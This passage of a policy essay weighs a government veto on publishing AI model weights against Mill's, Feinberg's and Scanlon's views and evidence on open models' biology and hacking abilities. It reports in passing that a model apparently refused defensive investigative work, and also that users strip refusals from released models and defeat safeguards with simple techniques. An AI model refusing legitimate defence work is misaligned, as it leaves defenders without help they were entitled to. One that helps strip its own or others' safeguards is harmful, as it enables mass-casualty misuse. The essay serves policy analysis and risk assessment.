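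If the act did apply, a court would ask much the same questions as under strict scrutiny, so the result would depend mainly on how narrow the veto was. The act's examples of a compelling interest do not include preventing an epidemic, but the list is not exhaustive. Montana's legislature could avoid the dispute by passing an exception, because the act is an ordinary statute. Cities and state agencies cannot, so the act limits them more than it limits the legislature.

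One of the New Hampshire proposals would put the right into the state constitution, so lawmakers could not undo it on their own. According to Lee and Castro, the proposal contains no exceptions, but courts have read limits into other broadly worded rights. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, a group that opposes these bills, told Route Fifty that the right to compute ends when the government has legitimate reasons for regulating access to AI.

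### Basic right, consumer protection or community norm

The four freedoms combine claims of different strength. The strongest is the claim to run and change software privately on one's own machine. People keep diaries, medical records and half-formed political ideas on their computers, and a government that could dictate what software they used could gain access to all of these. The claim therefore comes close to a basic right, though like other such rights it has limits.

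Demanding the means to modify a product looks more like a consumer-protection claim. Bode and Masnick (2026) list eight American states with right-to-repair laws, which are meant to help owners fix what they have bought. Farmers support such laws because they want to keep their tractors running without relying on the manufacturer. A similar law could require AI companies to give paying customers more control over the models they use. But a right to repair a tractor does not entitle anyone to buy a tractor that safety regulators have kept off the market.

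The rules that let people pass on copies and use the software for any purpose are mostly community norms. They allow thousands of strangers to combine their work without negotiating, and a project that breaks them may lose its volunteers. But people who never joined the community have no duty to follow its norms, and those norms cannot determine how much danger outsiders must accept.

A veto on publishing new weights mostly affects the consumer's claim and the community's norms. It would leave people free to run and change the models they already have. That would change if the government also made it a crime to keep leaked weights, because the police would have to search private computers to enforce the rule. The basic right would count heavily against such a veto.

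## Mill's harm principle and capabilities that others may misuse

A right to publish a model, or to run one at home, could still give way when other people are in danger. The best-known rule for deciding when is what philosophers now call the harm principle. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over an adult against their will only "to prevent harm to others", not for the person's own good or because other people think the behaviour foolish or wrong.

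Mill applied the harm principle to "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as to the law. An informal norm against publishing dangerous weights therefore also needs to be justified as preventing harm to others once people enforce it by shaming or shunning developers.

Under Mill's harm principle, society may interfere with conduct that harms others, but it doesn't have to. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives the example of a competitive examination. Whoever comes first causes the others loss and disappointment, but everyone is better off if people can compete, so society steps in only against fraud, treachery or force. A decision to interfere therefore has two stages. The first is to establish that the conduct affects other people's interests, since otherwise society has no say. If it does, "society has jurisdiction over it" (quoted in The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment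 of Desire*), and the second stage is to debate whether interfering would promote the general welfare. Supporters of a veto who show that a model could help a criminal have completed the first stage, but they still need to show that a veto would promote the general welfare.

Mill counted a probability of damage as well as actual damage, so opponents of collective approval cannot rely on the fact that nobody has suffered yet. He also thought governments should take precautions against crime before anyone commits it. But he feared that governments would abuse this power far more easily than the power to punish, because almost any legitimate activity could fairly be described as making some crime easier. This is true of language models, since one that writes good business letters can also write good fraudulent ones.

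### Angry mobs and poison shops

Mill's corn-dealer example, in chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, comes close to the problem of publishing weights. Mill says that anyone should be free to write in the press that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish a person who says the same thing to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The mob may act on the words before anyone can argue back.

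In *On Liberty*, Mill says people should be free to claim in a newspaper that corn-dealers starve the poor, but may be punished for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. Publishing model weights resembles the newspaper case in that the developer addresses no one in particular and a criminal would usually need time to turn the model into a weapon. But Mill was discussing opinions, and he says in the same passage that no one thinks actions should be as free as opinions. The speaker is dangerous because he persuades the mob, while a model can equip people who already intend harm. A closer comparison would be a shopkeeper who gives an axe to anyone who asks.

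In Mill's day people bought arsenic to kill rats, and occasionally to murder relatives. Mill wrote that the state would be right to ban poison if murder were its only use. Since poison also had good uses, he looked for rules that would hinder murderers without much hindering anyone else. He accepted warning labels, because no buyer could object to knowing that a drug was poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate purposes. Instead, he suggested that sellers could keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the type and amount of poison, and what the buyer said it was for. For buyers without a prescription, the law might also require a witness. These rules would cost honest customers very little while making it much harder for a murderer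 to escape detection.

Many developers label their models by publishing test results, which helps a hospital, for example, choose a suitable one. But while a label on poison protects the buyer, a label describing a model as unusually good at designing viruses would not protect the people at risk, and it might attract people who want to cause harm.

A register of recipients cannot work for published weights, because anyone who downloads the file can pass it on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. Within two weeks someone had posted them publicly online.

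A closed service is much closer to Mill's poison shop, since its developer can keep records and suspend accounts. Turning away a known offender resembles Mill's proposal that a man convicted of drunken violence should face a penalty if found drunk again. But a closed service can record everything a person types, which is a much greater loss of privacy than Mill's register of sales, especially for a dissident.

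Mill called his register of poison sales the only method he could see that would obstruct poisoners without a significant loss of liberty. He did not say what to do where a register is impossible. He could more easily reject tighter controls on poison because a register would catch most poisoners. Without one, the argument for restriction is stronger, and it is stronger still when the danger is an epidemic that could kill millions of people. Perhaps society should still settle for labels and put up with more crime, because a ban would hurt honest people. But a veto on publishing weights would burden honest users less than a ban on poison would, since they could still pay to use the model.

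Colouring poison was another way to make it safer. A British law of 1851 required most arsenic sold in small amounts to be mixed with soot or indigo, so that people would notice it in their food. Unlike a register of sales, the colouring stayed with the arsenic whoever had it. The nearest equivalent for weights is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, as Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did with text about biological threats. If such filtering proved hard enough to undo, a Millian would prefer it to a veto, because the public would lose only the dangerous skill.

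Mill accepted some licences. He would have let only people of good character sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and revoked their licences if their customers repeatedly caused trouble. But he objected to limiting the number of pubs just to make drink harder to get, because that inconveniences everyone "because there are some by whom the facility would be abused". Opponents of a veto could quote this line, but he wrote it about a temptation that mainly harms the drinker, and he treated instruments of crime separately.

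Mill also thought that rules making a product hard to get infringe the liberty of the buyer, not of the producer or seller. He regarded trade as a social act, which society may regulate. If publishing weights is like supplying a product, people who want to use the model have the main complaint against a veto. That would weaken the objection's first premise, that publishing is a basic liberty, but the hospital and the dissident could still object on their own behalf.

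### When someone else does the harm

If a terrorist uses a published model to make a virus, the developer has not infected anyone. The harm is mediated, meaning that it comes about only through another person's later free choice. Mill's principle is unclear about mediated harm. In one passage he says that the conduct society forbids must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" means likely. This suggests the forbidden act must itself cause the harm.

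*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* describes a broader reading of Mill's harm principle, which David Lyons, Jeremy Waldron and others have defended. On this reading, society may interfere with conduct that causes no harm if doing so prevents harm. The state could then require a bystander to rescue a drowning person whom the bystander did not push in. It could also stop a developer from publishing weights, and would not first have to prove that the developer would be a cause of any later attack. On the narrower reading, the developer can answer that the attack is entirely the terrorist's doing.

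The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic defence of that answer in 1959. They argued that a second person's later "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, unless the two were acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) reports that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted this rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and given it to a man who injected himself and died. The court held that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because the man had chosen to inject himself.

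The rule matches how people ordinarily think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in psychology experiments for Hart and Honoré's claim that people pick out free choices and abnormal events as causes. On this view the terrorist, not the developer, causes the deaths. But that would not show that a veto is wrong. In law, Kennedy had not killed anyone, but supplying heroin was still a crime. A legislature can ban the supply of something without treating suppliers as the cause of whatever their customers do with it.

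Courts also make exceptions to the rule. Suppose a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer negligently shoots the hostage. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that the officer acts freely enough to be liable, but that the gunman is still responsible. In a 1970 case, young offenders in government custody had damaged some yachts, and the House of Lords held that the government could be liable for their guards' carelessness. *Third Party Intervention in Tort* quotes one of the judges, Lord Reid, who said that the law often finds that a defendant caused a loss even though "one of the connecting links is deliberate human action". The comparison with a developer is imperfect because the guards were supposed to control the offenders, and a developer has no such control over people who download a model.

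Supplying the means for a crime can also make someone an accomplice. A man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer intends to murder someone with it may share the guilt. A developer who publishes model weights usually knows of no particular crime, so this rule would rarely apply. It would apply more clearly to someone who removed a model's refusals for a friend who had just described a plan to poison a water supply.

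The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Hart and Honoré put too much weight on whether the later act was free. He held that the more expectable an act is, "whether voluntary or not", the less likely it is to break the causal link with the earlier act. He also held that if someone needed only a slight push from another person to act, the act mostly reflects the character of the person pushed.

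Feinberg's two tests lead to different conclusions about publishing model weights. The developer does not push the terrorist to act, since the terrorist already wanted to kill people. But when millions of strangers can download a model, it is highly expectable that one of them will misuse it, even though the developer can't predict who. A developer who has seen evaluations showing that the model is good at designing viruses has good reason to expect such misuse.

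Even if the developer shares the blame, a veto might not have prevented the harm. Gardner, in *Causation in the Law*, discusses a man who sells a gun to a murderer who could easily have got another. On one leading test of causation, the seller contributed to the death, although refusing the sale would not have prevented it. A developer might likewise contribute to an attack that the attacker would otherwise have carried out with a rival's model. Since the harm principle permits interference only to prevent harm, the case for a veto depends on how much a release adds to what criminals can already do.

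### How much risk is too much

Feinberg's version of the harm principle covers risks as well as actual harm. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, he wrote that there is always a relevant reason for a criminal ban if it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm "or the unreasonable risk of harm" to others. It is difficult to decide which risks are unreasonable, because much of what people do puts others in a little danger. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, Fried argues that a requirement of harm to others cannot separate good risk-taking from bad.

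Feinberg (1984), in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law Volume 1*, weighs the probability of the harm, its gravity and the value of the conduct. The state may act on a less likely harm if it would be graver, but everyone should accept more risk when the conduct is more valuable to the person or to others. If we multiply probability by deaths, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that kills a million people is as bad as a thousand certain deaths. Feinberg gives no formula for comparing those deaths with the value of an open model, so somebody still has to make a judgment.

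A veto on publishing a model's weights takes away only the benefits that a closed service cannot provide, such as privacy and the freedom to alter the model. That loss is serious, but it is smaller than the model's whole value, which defenders of publication sometimes count as lost.

### Giving reasons and giving means

In 1972 the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon published a theory of free expression that he called Millian. It holds that a government may not justify restricting expression on the ground that people will come to believe something false, or that they will commit harmful acts merely because the expression convinced them the acts were worth performing. Scanlon argued that citizens who think for themselves could not accept a state with the authority to keep such expression from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that the theory limits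 the kinds of law a state may make and does not give speakers a right.

Scanlon treated expression differently when it gives people the means to do harm. He imagined a misanthropic inventor who has found a way for anyone to make nerve gas in their own kitchen. The law may stop him from handing out the gas in the street, and Scanlon thought it could equally stop him from handing out the recipe, even though the recipe is expression, because either would make it far easier for people to kill one another.

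Model weights are a means to act. They persuade nobody until someone runs the model, and supporters of a veto worry mostly about what a person could then do. So even if courts decided that weights are speech, Scanlon's theory would not prevent a veto on a model that helps people make weapons. But it would limit the reasons officials could give. They could not refuse a model because its answers might spread false beliefs about vaccines, or because its arguments for breaking a law were too persuasive. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* points out, the theory can protect the same act from one kind of interference and not from another.

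Reasons and means are sometimes hard to tell apart. The MIT lecture notes raise the question of which one a robber gets when someone tells him that a bank has poor security, since this is both a reason to choose that bank and a help in robbing it. A model could give both in a single answer. An approval body could largely avoid the problem by testing what people can do with the model and ignoring the opinions it produces.

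Gardner suggests that people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. This seems to favour the developer, because publishing weights gives only an opportunity. But Gardner is explaining who should answer for harm that has already happened, while Scanlon is asking what the state may forbid beforehand. A developer could therefore owe the victims nothing and still have no right to publish.

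Scanlon's recipe has practically no innocent use, whereas most people who download a model want it for ordinary work. A veto would therefore block more legitimate uses than silencing the inventor would. But a release can be dangerous even if almost all users are harmless. If ten million people download a model and one in a million of them wants to start an epidemic, ten people now have help with it. Because each of them might start one, that would be a good reason to deprive everyone else of the model, though helping ten shoplifters would not be.

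According to Godfrey-Smith (2026), Scanlon later disowned most of his 1972 paper. In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, Scanlon (2011) describes the right to free speech as a limit on government that people consider necessary to protect certain important values. On that approach, officials might sometimes be able to cite a model's power to persuade as a reason to restrict it, if they could show that those values would not suffer. The conclusion about nerve gas still holds, since almost any way of weighing the values would support it.

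### Four cases

A chemistry textbook explains why some compounds explode and others are poisonous, and a few readers might use it to hurt people. Scanlon's distinction does not settle whether to allow the book, because it gives readers means as well as understanding. Feinberg's weighing settles the question in favor of allowing it, because a would-be bomber still needs materials and practical skill, other books contain the same chemistry, and a country could hardly train chemists or doctors without such books. Requiring a certificate to buy one would repeat the mistake Mill saw in requiring a certificate for poison.

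A lock-picking guide offers more direct help with a crime. Locksmiths, hobbyists and people who have lost their keys use it too, and a burglar who has never read it can break a window instead. The harm is usually limited, the police can look for the burglar, and an insurer can pay for what was stolen. A Millian would allow the guide to be published, but would also allow the law to punish someone who taught a burglar to open the lock on a neighbour's door.

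A general model with ordinary skills is harder to judge, because some people will certainly use it to write fraudulent emails and simple malicious software, and the total losses could be large. But this is also true of telephone fraud. Each crime is fairly small, and the police can pursue the criminal, although many will escape. If similar models are already public, a veto would prevent very little of this misuse. The benefits go to a huge number of people, so a Millian should allow publication and rely on labels and on punishing fraud.

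Suppose that testers give beginners a set of laboratory tasks that use harmless substitutes for a dangerous virus. Beginners with the model complete most of the tasks, while those with only the internet fail, and no public model gives similar help. The possible harm is enormous, one misuser could cause it, and punishment afterwards would not save the victims. Nobody could keep a register of who has the weights. A closed service would still provide most of the model's benefits, and the developer could publish a version without the dangerous skill. A veto on publishing these weights is compatible with the harm principle, and it seems justified unless the tests are badly flawed.

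A Millian would therefore draw the line between a general model with ordinary skills and a model shown to give beginners serious help with a biological weapon. The test is how much grave and irreversible harm the release would make possible, and whether a milder measure could prevent it. Model size and the number of people who might misuse the model in small ways are poor substitutes for that test.

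Some models will be borderline cases. One that is very good at finding flaws in software could help criminals shut down hospitals, but it could also help hospitals find and fix the flaws first. Delaying publication while they do so might prevent most of the harm. If it would, a delay is better than a permanent refusal by Mill's standard, which is to choose the rule that least hinders honest people.

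### Stopping "harm" from covering everything

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in 1999 that the harm principle had collapsed because both sides of every dispute could claim to be preventing harm, and the principle could no longer decide between them. People who wanted to ban pornography or drugs, for example, had stopped calling them immoral and instead described the harm they did. Something similar could happen with AI. An official who wanted to block a model could point to lost jobs, false news, biased answers or damage to children's schoolwork, and each complaint might have some truth in it.

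Part of the trouble comes from the word "harm". Jacobson (2000) observes that Feinberg, who coined the term "harm principle", meant harm that wrongs someone, but later writers usually let any harm count as a reason to interfere. Feinberg's narrower meaning rules out some of the official's complaints. A translator who loses work to an open model has suffered a real loss, as has the candidate who comes second in Mill's examination, but neither has been cheated or attacked. Scanlon's early theory would rule out the complaint about false news, at least as a reason for the state to restrict expression.

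Fraud wrongs its victims, so a definition of harm alone cannot exclude it as a reason to block a release. The standard must also set thresholds for evidence and magnitude, as in Buytaert's standard, which would block a release only on clear evidence about mass-casualty harm. A Millian would also ask the approval body to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. Other laws could still deal with bias and ordinary fraud.

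Feinberg's weighing could undermine these limits. If graver harm needs less probability to justify restriction, someone who says that a model might kill everybody seems to need hardly any evidence. To prevent this, the standard has to require a minimum of evidence, however grave the alleged harm. But an approval body that followed this standard would approve a dangerous model if nobody could yet demonstrate the danger. Careful testing before publication makes this mistake less likely, but testers may not think to look for the right danger.

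## Evidence on how much harm published weights add

If a criminal can already do something with a search engine or another developer's model, refusing to publish one more model that helps with it prevents very little. A veto is therefore useful only against marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model adds beyond that of existing tools. NTIA used this measure in 2024 so that the government would not treat open models more strictly than other technologies that pose similar risks.

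### How to measure marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had set out a method earlier that year in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its main steps are:

1. Identify the threat, including who might misuse a model and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people could do without open models.
3. Look at the defences that already exist.
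4. Gather evidence of how much an open model would add, given those defences.
5. Work out how difficult and costly it would be to defend against the addition.

Suppose criminals break into 20 hospital networks a year despite the hospitals' existing defences. With a newly published model, they would break into 50 if the hospitals changed nothing, so the model's marginal risk is 30 break-ins a year. If a cheap software update would prevent 25 of those 30, the marginal risk falls to 5. But if hospitals take three years to install the update, the marginal risk stays close to 30 for most of that time.

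When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to published studies, they found too little research to say how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise, a version of Meta's Llama 2 without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the 1918 flu virus. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show how much the model had added.

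In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them. It also warned that proof of a danger might arrive only after someone had built or released a model that posed it. Since then, governments have begun testing leading open models, researchers have run controlled trials with beginners, and the best open models can now carry out long parts of a cyberattack without help. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with the tools people already have.

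### Worst-case tests and filtered training data

Because users can remove a published model's refusals, a useful test has to examine what a malicious user could do with the model. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology.

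This evaluation was better than most because it had both a worst case and a baseline. But on the practical biology test where gpt-oss came so close to OpenAI's best closed model, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the leading models all scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The test can hardly show which model is more dangerous if they all do almost as well as the experts.

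The baseline can also rise over time. If each developer compares its model with the last one published by someone else, each increase may look small while the total is large. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm a model will eventually make possible, and they want later changes to trigger a new comparison. To keep the baseline from rising, an approval body could also compare each model with a fixed one, such as what people could do with the open models of 2024.

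Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data for models with about seven billion weights each. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering may therefore help most with knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

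Filtering training data may also work less well for some specialised models. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. James Black and colleagues later restored part of the missing ability, though the model still did only slightly better than chance on one of their main tests. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing it.

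### Trials with beginners

The strongest evidence for a veto would be a trial in which beginners with a model completed dangerous laboratory work that beginners with only the internet could not. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a trial of this kind, randomly assigning 153 beginners to use either leading AI models or only the internet. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group.

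That result is reassuring, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

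In 2026, Calvin Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores.

Together, the two trials suggest that AI helped beginners far more with knowledge than with practical laboratory skills. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would need both. But the trials used models from 2025, and open models have since improved a great deal. An approval body would learn more from repeating the laboratory trial with a leading open model from 2026 than from another written test.

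### Government tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, before Kimi K3's weights were public, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on real software flaws and a simulated company network. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

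The first test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second test was a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished six and seven times out of ten. The network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access.

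The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal who buys ordinary access has to get past those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Comparing ability alone therefore understates what an open model adds for someone a closed service would refuse.

Kimi K3 soon lost its lead among open models. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model outscored two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. The security firm Irregular later tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open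 model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic's researchers were more alarmed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that simple techniques usually defeated its safeguards. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, counts 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release that spring. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so tests by others are useful. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

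### How far open models trail closed ones

NTIA wanted the government to track how long a new ability takes to pass from closed models to open ones. Several groups now estimate this lag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch researcher Barry, does the same for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests of various abilities and separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

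| What was compared | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Secret tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

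Public tests may overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers can train for them. The groups also use different tests, so Barry's figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since the summer. No comparable public figure exists for biology, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

Open models can also be much cheaper. UK AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. The same amount of use cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model. An attacker can partly make up for a model's lower capability by trying many more times.

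The lag affects how useful a veto is. If a body had blocked only Kimi K3, criminals would have had to wait only about a month for GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking. Both come from Chinese companies, so an American veto would have stopped neither. A veto that bound every capable developer could keep an ability out of open models for as long as they all complied.

The lag also gives an approval body advance warning. Officials can examine a dangerous skill in a closed model months before any open model has it, and decide what they would do before a developer applies. Defenders can use the same months to repair their systems. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. The value of an extra six months depends largely on whether people use it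 to install repairs.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and many other companies argued in an open letter that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They granted that nobody can control weights after release. But they thought open models would let many teams find and fix flaws, while relying on a few closed models would leave a few points where everything could fail at once.

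Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied within days in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposed banning open models as a category and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted both open and closed models tested before release to settle such questions. Both sides have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

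Biology and software do differ in the way Amodei describes. A browser maker can send one repair to hundreds of millions of computers, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. But his example also depends on a model being able to get an attacker through the laboratory work, and the beginners in Hong's trial mostly failed at that. They might succeed with a much better model, so the trial doesn't refute him.

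There is good evidence that AI helps software defenders, but much of it comes from closed models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in February 2026, more than all sources combined reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers credit better models and their own better methods for separating real flaws from false alarms. Defenders can therefore gain a great deal without published weights if the developer chooses to give them access.

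The case for open models is strongest for defenders whom closed models don't serve. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Claude refused much of the investigative work, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai said it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects. But Z.ai already controlled the model, so the result is little evidence that the weights need to be published.

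A published security fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before the update reaches users, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the delay. For six Firefox releases, the model worked out the flaw from the published fix and built an attack that could steal files and passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Mozilla could respond by shipping fixes sooner, but a volunteer project with no full-time staff would find that harder.

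### Misuse so far

The clearest harm from published weights involves images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single forum for child sexual abuse material in one month, and thousands of them broke British law. The foundation reported that most offenders were using Stable Diffusion, an open image model that runs on a home computer. Published weights add risk here because an operator can block such requests on a closed service but not on a model that people run themselves. But a veto limited to the most capable models would not have covered Stable Diffusion.

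Known cases of hacking with open models are less dramatic. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked to a Russian state hacking group. The malware used an open Qwen model to generate commands for collecting files from victims' computers. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model probably added little. A month later the security company ESET announced the first AI-driven ransomware, which used gpt-oss, but it turned out to be a research project at New York University.

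Criminals misuse closed models as well. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The company noticed, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have been monitoring their use.

By early October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

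### What the evidence supports at each level of ability

There is almost no case for vetoing a model whose general ability is well behind that of the best open models, because anyone who wants to misuse it can already download something better. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well below the closed frontier. Specialised models, such as image generators and models of DNA, are exceptions because they can be dangerous in one field without having any general ability. An approval body should therefore compare a model with existing tools for each danger separately, and not rely on its overall score.

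Near-frontier models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, are a few months behind the best closed ones. They have shown real hacking ability in tests, which justifies checking them before release and holding them back for weeks or a few months while defenders fix vulnerabilities. The evidence does not support a permanent refusal on this ground, since rivals soon publish equally capable models and no serious attack is yet known. A laboratory trial showing that one of these models gave beginners substantial help with a pathogen would be a reason to refuse it for much longer.

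No developer has yet published a model that clearly beats the best closed ones at dangerous tasks, so the evidence about frontier releases is indirect. Such a release would probably carry the highest marginal risk, because criminals would otherwise have no equivalent and defenders would not have had months to prepare. The closed models' results on the Chrome flaws are enough to justify withholding the weights of a model with similar or greater skill until defenders have had time to use it. In biology, neither side can yet cite a laboratory trial of such a model.

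## Imposing risk on others, and liability as an alternative to approval

Someone who publishes a capable model usually exposes other people to a chance of harm. This is awkward for libertarians, who believe that each person has rights over their body and property that others may not violate. If imposing any risk violates those rights, nobody may drive a car or go out with a cold. But if only actual harm violates them, someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger has done nothing wrong when the gun doesn't fire.

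In a 2012 survey of the debate, the philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff called the threat to ordinary life the "problem of paralysis". The obvious alternative, allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harm, ignores who benefits and who is harmed. An open model might save software companies a lot of money while harming patients in a hospital that never used it.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to keep a right against risk without forbidding everything. The first counts only risks above some threshold as violations. The second lets people infringe the right if they compensate those affected. The article finds serious practical problems with both. A threshold works especially badly for catastrophes. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic that kills eight million of the world's eight billion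 people. Each person's risk of dying is one in a million, which most people would ignore, but the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, found that John Locke's natural-rights tradition, which people usually associate with leaving business alone, looks very different when applied to pollution. Smoke that drifts onto a neighbour's land crosses a boundary much as a trespasser does. By the same reasoning, someone who defends publishing weights as a natural right has to consider the rights of the people the model endangers. Weights differ from smoke because someone else must choose to misuse them, but the people at risk have not consented in either case.

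### What Nozick would allow

Robert Nozick gave the best-known libertarian treatment of risk in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures a person's rights as a boundary and asks when others may cross it without permission if they pay full compensation. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened.

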